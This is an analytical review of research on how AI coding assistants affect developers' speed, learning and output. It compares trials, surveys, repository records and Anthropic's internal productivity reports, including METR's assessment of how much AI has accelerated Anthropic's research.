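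In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes faster, in roughly 23 minutes compared with 25, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This probably understates how much AI helped, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because the others struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial so that the quiz would measure what people had learned about Trio. The hints also made the trial a worse test of speed, since developers use AI partly for help with forgotten syntax.

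The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors, and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Debugging is still a bad skill to lose, because someone has to notice when an agent's code is wrong.

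In this trial, at least, people seemed to be aware that they learned less with AI. Those with AI found the programming easier but rated their own learning lower than the others did. Both groups enjoyed the work. So the misjudgement of speed in the first METR trial doesn't necessarily extend to learning. Perhaps it's easier to notice that you can't explain a piece of code than that a job took 20 minutes longer than it would have without AI.

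### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the participants' screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
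| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. The low average for AI users therefore came from the half who let AI do most of the thinking. The two people in the top row worked almost the same way as those who had AI write everything, but they also asked follow-up questions. Of all the habits, repeatedly asking AI to fix code was the slowest and led to the least learning.

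These groups are tiny, and Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to them. Curious or able participants may be more likely both to ask why the code works and to do well on a quiz. Others may keep asking AI for repairs because they understand so little. Anthropic accepts that the comparison doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores. To test that, researchers would have to tell a random half of the AI users to ask for explanations and the other half to ask only for code.

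Some support for the idea comes from outside programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI judged and guided them. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures, which is a very large effect. These results may mean that people learn when they do the practising and AI comments on it. The review describes this explanation as plausible but not established, because the trials randomised what the AI offered people, not how hard they thought.

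How far the results apply to coding agents is uncertain, because GPT-4o in a chat window is old and limited compared with Claude Code or Codex. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, since people no longer have to think through how to word each question. That is reasonable, but their trial didn't test it. The quiz came straight after the work, so it can't show whether the gap would last for months or close once people had used Trio a few more times. Some developers may not need to know Trio if an agent handles it well.

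The trial also did not test whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, as some of them fear. An expert who stops writing routine code may forget details but keep the judgement needed to review it. Researchers could test this by having developers complete similar tasks by hand before and after several months of heavy agent use, and comparing them with a group that kept coding by hand, though that group would now be difficult to recruit.

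### Effort that people don't notice

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured how hard people were working mentally while AI helped them understand code. It used a tactile detection response task, in which people respond to a small vibration while doing something else. The busier their minds are, the longer they take to respond. Reaction times were 11.2% longer with AI, and they stayed longer during a later quiz without it. But participants' own ratings of workload and difficulty didn't differ significantly between working with AI and working without it.

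Scores on the four-question quiz of understanding were also almost the same with and without AI, so the extra effort seems to have brought no benefit. This is a milder result than Shen and Tamkin's, perhaps because people were reading existing code instead of learning to write something new, or because a four-question quiz can detect only large differences.

The study attributes the slower reactions to a "dual-task penalty", the extra mental effort of dealing with the AI and the code at once, so they needn't mean that the code had become harder to understand. That fits some developers' accounts of feeling drained after sessions in which the agent did most of the typing. The evidence that people didn't notice the extra effort is weaker, because a questionnaire can fail to show a significant difference when people do feel a small one. But if the result holds up, developers can misjudge their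 effort as well as their speed, and surveys asking whether AI makes work less tiring will have the same weakness as those asking whether it makes work faster.

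## Self-reported gains compared with records of work

METR's second trial had problems because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Surveys and work records avoid this because they don't require anyone to give up AI. But neither shows directly what the same people would have produced without it. Survey respondents have to imagine that, and researchers studying work records have to infer it from other developers or earlier months.

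### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years and used coding agents for seven months. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so the respondents may well have stronger views about AI than most technical workers.

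One question asked about speed, and the median answer was 3x. Three more questions asked about value:

- how many months it would take, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

Someone whose work is twice as valuable with AI should answer the three questions with two months, about two copies, and a half. The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected task substitution to make the speed figure higher than these, and was surprised that the gap wasn't wider.

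METR also asked about other years for one of the value questions. The median respondent estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

METR asked about value in several ways, partly to check whether people's answers agreed. It gave respondents points for suspicious answers, such as working time that added up to 150% or more, and removed anyone with more than five points. This removed only 10 of the original 359 respondents. The rule was fairly lenient, since someone whose answers about months and copies differed by a factor of three got just one point.

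The answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, but two results puzzled METR. The questions about months and fractions should have produced about the same uplift, but the answers differed noticeably. The answers about copies weren't clearly higher, although METR expected them to be because people sharing one job lose time coordinating.

Even perfect agreement among a person's answers would only have shown that they answered each question from the same belief. Someone who thinks AI doubles the value of their work will answer "two months", "two copies" and "a half", whether or not they are right. Respondents may also have noticed that the questions overlapped and made their answers match.

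The survey's estimate for March 2025 was 1.3x. METR points out that this is close to what developers in its first trial believed at about that time, but their measured speedup was 0.84x, meaning they were slower with the tools. The survey covered a much wider range of work than the trial, so 1.3x may have been right for many respondents, but its similarity to the trial developers' mistaken belief is no reason to trust it.

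### METR's staff, the highest answers and the salary question

METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group in the survey. They know about the perception gap in the first trial, so they may have made their estimates more accurate or overcorrected. Their work may also differ from other people's, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards thinking their lower estimates are more accurate.

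Selection could also contribute. Far more than 2% of METR's staff responded, so its respondents probably include a larger share of people with no strong feelings about AI. METR could test whether knowing about the trial lowers people's answers by describing it to a random half of respondents before asking the questions, though this wouldn't show which answers are closer to the truth.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. It was suspicious of two other claims because the descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It had too little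 information to judge the remaining two. METR acknowledges that these checks leave a lot of room for its researchers' own bias. The overall result is a median, so seven people out of 349 have almost no effect on it.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This seems broadly consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. It didn't know people's salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. The answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. Employers also get most of the benefit when an employee produces more, so an employee's offer is a poor measure of how much AI adds. Someone might pay to keep AI because they enjoy it or dread working without it. METR suggests asking employers what they would pay, and taking AI away from some respondents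 for a month so that their answers have consequences.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer merged into its main code per month. It paid for Cursor and Claude Code and set no limits on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

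Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. This comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the comparison group went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36x.

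The main estimate is 1.46x at the level of AI use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The second part is less certain because productive developers also build up more AI use. The whole estimate assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed as much as their colleagues' did. The two groups had similar trends before adoption, which supports this assumption, but some people may have started using AI in the same month they decided to work harder.

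Two statistical methods designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times gave smaller average effects, of 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use, because they attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. AI probably raised the number of pull requests, but much of the doubling may have had other causes.

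Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, though it gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers also worked on more days (15.2 a month, up from 14.1), which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

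The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. This difference fits METR's first trial, in which developers were slower with AI on large, long-established projects. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not fully explain the gap.

### From code to releases on GitHub

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where people store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used GitHub Copilot. Their study covers autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time (such as Claude Code running on the developer's own computer), and autonomous agents that work remotely until a task is done.

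The study matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had made a pull request on the same calendar date one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The comparison therefore counts any other change between the two years as an effect of AI.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI features. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines. Even if busy periods caused the whole 23% increase, they would explain only a small part of the 109% increase among people who adopted supervised agents.

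The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, it counts only what the agents themselves added, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests created | +11% | +65% | +72% |
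| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The study's headline result is a 180% rise in coding activity and a 30% rise in releases (packaged versions of the software for people to use), but these figures cover different tools. The 180% adds up the commit estimates for all three kinds of tool, while the 30% leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. For autocomplete and supervised agents alone, commits rose by about 145%, which is still much more than the 30% rise in releases.

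The averages also give every developer equal weight. Someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts the same as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, but by 62% among the most active quarter. These developers' total output therefore grew by a smaller percentage than the averages.

The estimates for releases include only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, as 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users had. These developers are probably more active than the rest, so part of the drop from commits to releases could reflect who is in the sample. But Demirer and colleagues report that the pattern holds across developers with different levels of earlier activity.

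Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) independently measured the effect of autocomplete by combining randomised trials at three companies, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers using AI completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. This result is consistent with the 36% increase in commits, but the range is too wide to test that figure closely.

### From releases to use

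Demirer and colleagues also looked at how much new software was released and whether people used it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, to about 13,000 a month. New apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, saw little change.

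Total use of each month's new apps during their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores with usage data. For iPhone apps, the measure of use was the number of ratings. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that users aren't getting apps that suit them better. However, the number of apps that reach an audience can rise even when their share falls. If new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some of the extra apps may therefore be finding small audiences, even though total use hasn't grown.

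### Review as a bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains mainly by human work that AI hasn't sped up. They use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort:

H = [θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

G is the factor by which output from the previous stage grows, and H is the factor by which this stage's output grows. θ is how much the stage depends on the incoming output, and ρ reflects how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. This value of ρ means that more incoming output is a poor substitute for human effort.

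Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the actual figure was 1.51. If AI could write unlimited code, G^−3 would fall to zero and the number of files would be multiplied by only 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Repeating the calculation for the later stages predicts only a 9% increase in releases. Releases rose 20% after the adoption of supervised agents, which suggests that these agents also help with later stages.

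The model illustrates how a bottleneck could work, but it doesn't show that human effort is the cause. Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to fit only five results, and AI that wrote longer code that accomplished no more would produce a similar steep drop at the start.

Review by colleagues can also explain only a limited part of the drop from lines of code to releases, because they normally review code after someone creates a pull request, and most of the drop comes before then. With supervised agents, lines of code rose to 8.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose to only 1.65 times. That gap is more than four-fifths of the whole drop on a logarithmic scale. Wordier code and the developer's own checking are more likely causes of this part, while review could help to explain the smaller drop that follows.

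Data from the business software company are better evidence of a review bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1x but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same person in the same month.

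The company merged most of the extra code anyway, by relying less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, so merged output could double.

Code quality didn't obviously decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures don't capture outages, undiscovered defects, or code that will be hard to maintain.

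One test of the bottleneck explanation would be to move people to the later stages and see whether releases rise. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer recommends something similar to employers, with smaller teams and more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

### Low-value work, delays and poor measures

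Some of the extra code may be less valuable. The rise in apps that hardly anyone rates is consistent with this, since AI makes it easy to publish ideas that wouldn't previously have been worth the effort. But good new apps might also go unnoticed among so many others, and Demirer and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. At the software company, the growth in features and bug fixes suggests that developers weren't just filling their time with trivial work. However, Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones that AI had introduced, and they didn't measure the value of any of the added code.

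The benefits may also take time to appear. The company's estimated gain grew from 1.51x three months after a developer adopted AI to 1.99x after nine months. He and colleagues compare this to the spread of computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, when companies benefited only after reorganising their work and training people.

Better models could produce the same pattern without any learning. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release, the increase in commits shrank and levelled off during 2025, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Demirer and colleagues therefore attribute most of the later growth to better models, although they couldn't separate this effect from learning. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

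Gains could take longer to appear in releases than in commits, because a release can take months of work. In the GitHub data, the increase in releases grew gradually after adoption. Following the same developers for another year would show whether the gap between commits and releases narrows.

Counting releases may also understate the gain. One release can contain a single bug fix or six months of new features, so a developer who publishes 20% more releases may be putting more into each one as well. The study covers only public repositories, and many companies update their websites continuously without publishing a release on GitHub.

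Even the direction of the change can depend on what researchers count. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports that average monthly commits per repository fell from 19.2 to 7.7 after projects adopted AI, although the decline in the trend after adoption wasn't statistically significant in its main group of projects. The drop doesn't necessarily contradict the increase per developer. Demirer and colleagues found that developers spread their work over more repositories after adopting agents. Projects may also receive fewer commits as they age.

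### How the survey compares with the records

The survey's median speedup of 3x is close to the 2.8x increase in commits on GitHub. Its value estimates, from 1.4x to 2x, are closer to the 1.46x increase in pull requests at the software company and the 1.3x increase in releases. People who say they are three times as fast may be thinking of how much code they produce. But the studies cover different people and tools, and neither pull requests nor releases measure value, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

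A better test would be to ask developers how much they gain and then measure their work. To METR's knowledge, only its first trial had done this using the same measure for both. METR also warns that most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most surveys date from 2025 or later. The gains reported in surveys may therefore be larger partly because the tools have improved.

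### Perceived and objective results across 45 studies

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants and compared perceived and objective results in the 27 that explicitly examined productivity. Of the 90 results based on people's perceptions, 71.1% were positive and 6.7% negative, compared with 54.5% and 14.3% of the 77 based on objective measures. Most of the remaining results showed no effect.

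The two sets of results often came from different people doing different work, so this difference isn't a perception gap in the sense used for METR's first trial. The comparison also considers only the direction of each result, so it treats a 2% gain and a 50% gain the same. The statistical tests didn't fully account for the fact that some studies contributed several results, and Wittig and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

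The wording of survey questions may explain part of the difference. Some surveys ask whether people agree that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees might mean that AI made no difference or that it slowed them down, so a slowdown can be counted as no effect. A scale from "much slower" to "much faster" would separate the two answers.

The studies are also hard to combine because they used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. Even for the time taken to finish a task, some used a clock, while others relied on percentage guesses or comments in interviews. The objective results still lean positive, so the optimism is at least partly justified. Developers' opinions were mixed. Most results about time were positive, but five of the eight about the quality of the tools themselves were negative, mostly because of complaints about inaccurate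 output.

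## How staff at AI companies rate the tools they build

Staff at AI companies use coding agents heavily and get new models before the public. Their employers can also check what staff say against internal records. But these staff are judging tools their own company builds and sells. Anthropic has published the most about its staff, starting with a study from August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were its most capable models.

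### Anthropic's 2025 study

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of internal Claude Code sessions. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They recalled that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and got 20% more done.

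These averages are approximate because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people to choose from ranges, such as 40–60% more done in the same time. It had six ranges for gains but only one option for getting less done, so someone who had lost 5% of their output would have given the same answer as someone who had lost half. All gains above 100% also fell into a single range, which 14% of respondents chose.

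Anthropic asked for each respondent's name in the first question, and it acknowledges that employees who weren't anonymous may have exaggerated how much its product helped them. It found 68 respondents through posts on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly. Either way, people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to answer.

Work records suggest some real gain. When Anthropic's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. Anthropic thinks this roughly supports the reported 50% gain, but the 67% comes from a before-and-after count with no comparison group. At the business software company that He and colleagues studied, AI seemed to explain only part of a similar increase.

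Anthropic also suggests that its staff may have avoided the slowdown found in METR's first trial by learning which tasks to hand over. They tended to give Claude tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check. They kept design decisions and work that depended on knowing their own code well for themselves. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. These habits would avoid several likely causes of the slowdown, but the developers in METR's trial could also choose not to use AI on any given task, and they still lost time.

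Some of the reported gain came from extra work. Respondents said that 27% of what they did with Claude, or about 16% of all their work, wouldn't have been done otherwise. This included documentation, tests, exploratory experiments and nice-to-have dashboards. Fixes for small annoyances that people would normally put off made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks. The survey measured how much work people got done but not its value, so a useful experiment and an unneeded dashboard could both count towards the 50% gain.

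For most types of task, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks with Claude because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Session records show that between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 per session on average, while the number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This is evidence that Claude could work for longer between instructions, but it doesn't measure the quality of the results. Engineers said they still checked most of them.

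### Less practice and fewer questions from juniors

Several of the engineers Anthropic interviewed worried about their skills. One said that when they fixed hard bugs by hand, they used to read a lot of code and documentation that turned out to be irrelevant to the bug but taught them how the whole system worked. With Claude, they now go straight to the problem and skip that reading.

A related worry, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", is that people need coding skills to check Claude's work but get less practice when they use Claude. One interviewee cared about this much more than about being able to code independently. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

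Shen and Tamkin's later trial offers some support for the worry, because people who had used AI did especially badly on questions about debugging. But those people were learning a new library, and Anthropic didn't test whether its own engineers had lost any skill. Some of the engineers weren't concerned. One said their skills were certainly fading, but that they no longer needed those skills and could get them back. Others kept in practice by occasionally doing a job by hand even though they knew Claude could do it.

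Claude also answered questions that people used to ask colleagues. One employee sent it 80–90% of their questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them less often, but thought the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, so it's hard to say how common these experiences were in the company.

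The study contains little of the sleepless excitement that Ronacher and Steinberger described that year. One person said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Respondents said that 44% of their work with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. An engineer who had programmed for 25 years described the change as the end of an era, while another had discovered that they enjoyed what code could do more than they enjoyed writing it. The questionnaire had no questions about lost sleep or trouble stopping, so some of either could have gone unreported.

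### From 1.5x to 12x

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains since then.

| Date | Who answered | Reported gain | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x on average | People gave their names and chose from ranges |
| March 2026 | 130 staff | 4x median | "Output" can mean quantity or value |
| Mid-2026 | Users of Mythos 5 | About 6x | Self-reports without a measured comparison |
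| October 2026 | Users of the strongest internal model | About 12x on average | Informal Slack polls and interviews |

An Anthropic system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests, also reported a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among "power users", according to a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong. The thread's author suspected the figures were inflated. A mean that far above the median suggests a few people gave very high answers. Power users probably gain more than the average employee.

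The 4x figure from March concerned Mythos Preview, a model whose system card Anthropic published in April. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a real gain of this size would be a reason to expect much faster AI progress. Redwood wanted Anthropic to give its own estimate of the true figure, using a precise definition, and preferably to let a third party survey its staff. One possible definition is how many times faster the same people would have to work without AI to make the same progress.

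According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, a researcher who runs 20 experiments in a month instead of five can reasonably report a 4x gain, but the extra 15 are probably worth less on average than the five they would have picked anyway.

Reports differ on whether the 12x figure is an average or a maximum. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that people felt, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that staff thought the model let them work up to 12 times faster. It adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't translate into an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had raised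 similar doubts in May about a small staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

In August 2025, only 14% of respondents claimed to have more than doubled their output, so the median was at most about 2x. Seven months later, the median was 4x. Different answer formats don't fully explain this rise. The polls reached different people, but the models had also improved a great deal.

Even if staff overestimate, the trend is accurate as long as they always do so by the same proportion, but there is good reason to think that the error has changed. To answer the question, people have to imagine doing their current job without AI. In August 2025, most still did a lot of their work by hand. By October 2026, many had probably not done so for months, and some were doing work they would never have tried without an agent. Their estimates may have become less reliable as the tools got better.

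### Eight times as much merged code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been roughly constant for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. Anthropic warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. It says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

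Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the 8x implies about the value of a researcher's work. He stresses that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree. His simplest model is:

U = M^β

M is how many times more code people produce, β is the share of their time spent coding before AI, and U is their value uplift. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. The model assumes that AI doesn't speed up other parts of the job, such as choosing experiments or writing up results, so extra code adds less and less value.

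That model assumes a fixed degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general model, in which a parameter called the elasticity of substitution (σ) lets this degree vary. If σ is low, code is of little use without more of the other work, and if it is high, one can largely replace the other.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Value uplift |
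|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift is almost the same whether or not code can replace other work, because output rises eightfold in both cases. If code is of little use by itself, people will spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding extremely fast, which leaves them much more time for everything else. If code can replace other work, people will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out. This is partly a coincidence, and the cancellation is closest when output rises by about 7.4x.

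The result depends much more on β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because most people he asked found that reasonable. The same formula would give 1.9x if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3x if they had spent 70%. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary this number.

Kwa also considers whether the new code might be worth less than the old. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers his estimate of the uplift to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, useful output has risen only 4.4x and the uplift is about 1.8x to 2.1x.

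Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth in code per person, which was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models didn't seem much wordier to him. But he points out that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

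Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use agents to diagram all the dependencies in a project, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The model accounts for some of this, because additional code is worth less in it. It doesn't account for people spending too much time on code because they enjoy it, which Kwa lists as a separate problem. If researchers at Anthropic have anything like Ronacher's habit of building tools he didn't use, the 8x would include a lot of code that contributes nothing, yet that code would count in the calculation as evidence of how valuable code is.

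Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably over 2x, with 2.5x a reasonable central estimate. The true figure would be higher if AI also helps with other work. An uplift of 2.5x is large, but well below the median of 4x that staff reported in March 2026. Code output was then about 5.8 times its old level. For Kwa's simplest model to give 4x, AI would also have had to make people nearly three times as productive at everything other than coding.

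### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff then examined Anthropic's internal evidence, working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

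*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes METR's description of its access to information at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, the number of staff, spending on agents, code counts, and surveys of how much each team thought AI helped. It also interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with the two researchers it believes know the most about measuring acceleration at Anthropic. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

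METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of what follows.

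#### Progress at about twice the earlier rate

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of Anthropic's scores up to Mythos Preview, reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5.

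The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

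Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

The index could overstate how fast AI is progressing, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving less at other work. Infobae reports that METR is also concerned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In that case, part of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

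#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace by about 1.7x. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

New training methods could also explain faster AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which uses public data, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress at every company even if no researcher is working any faster.

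METR says that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but that staff's reports of dramatic gains were hard to interpret. Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work had contributed less so far.

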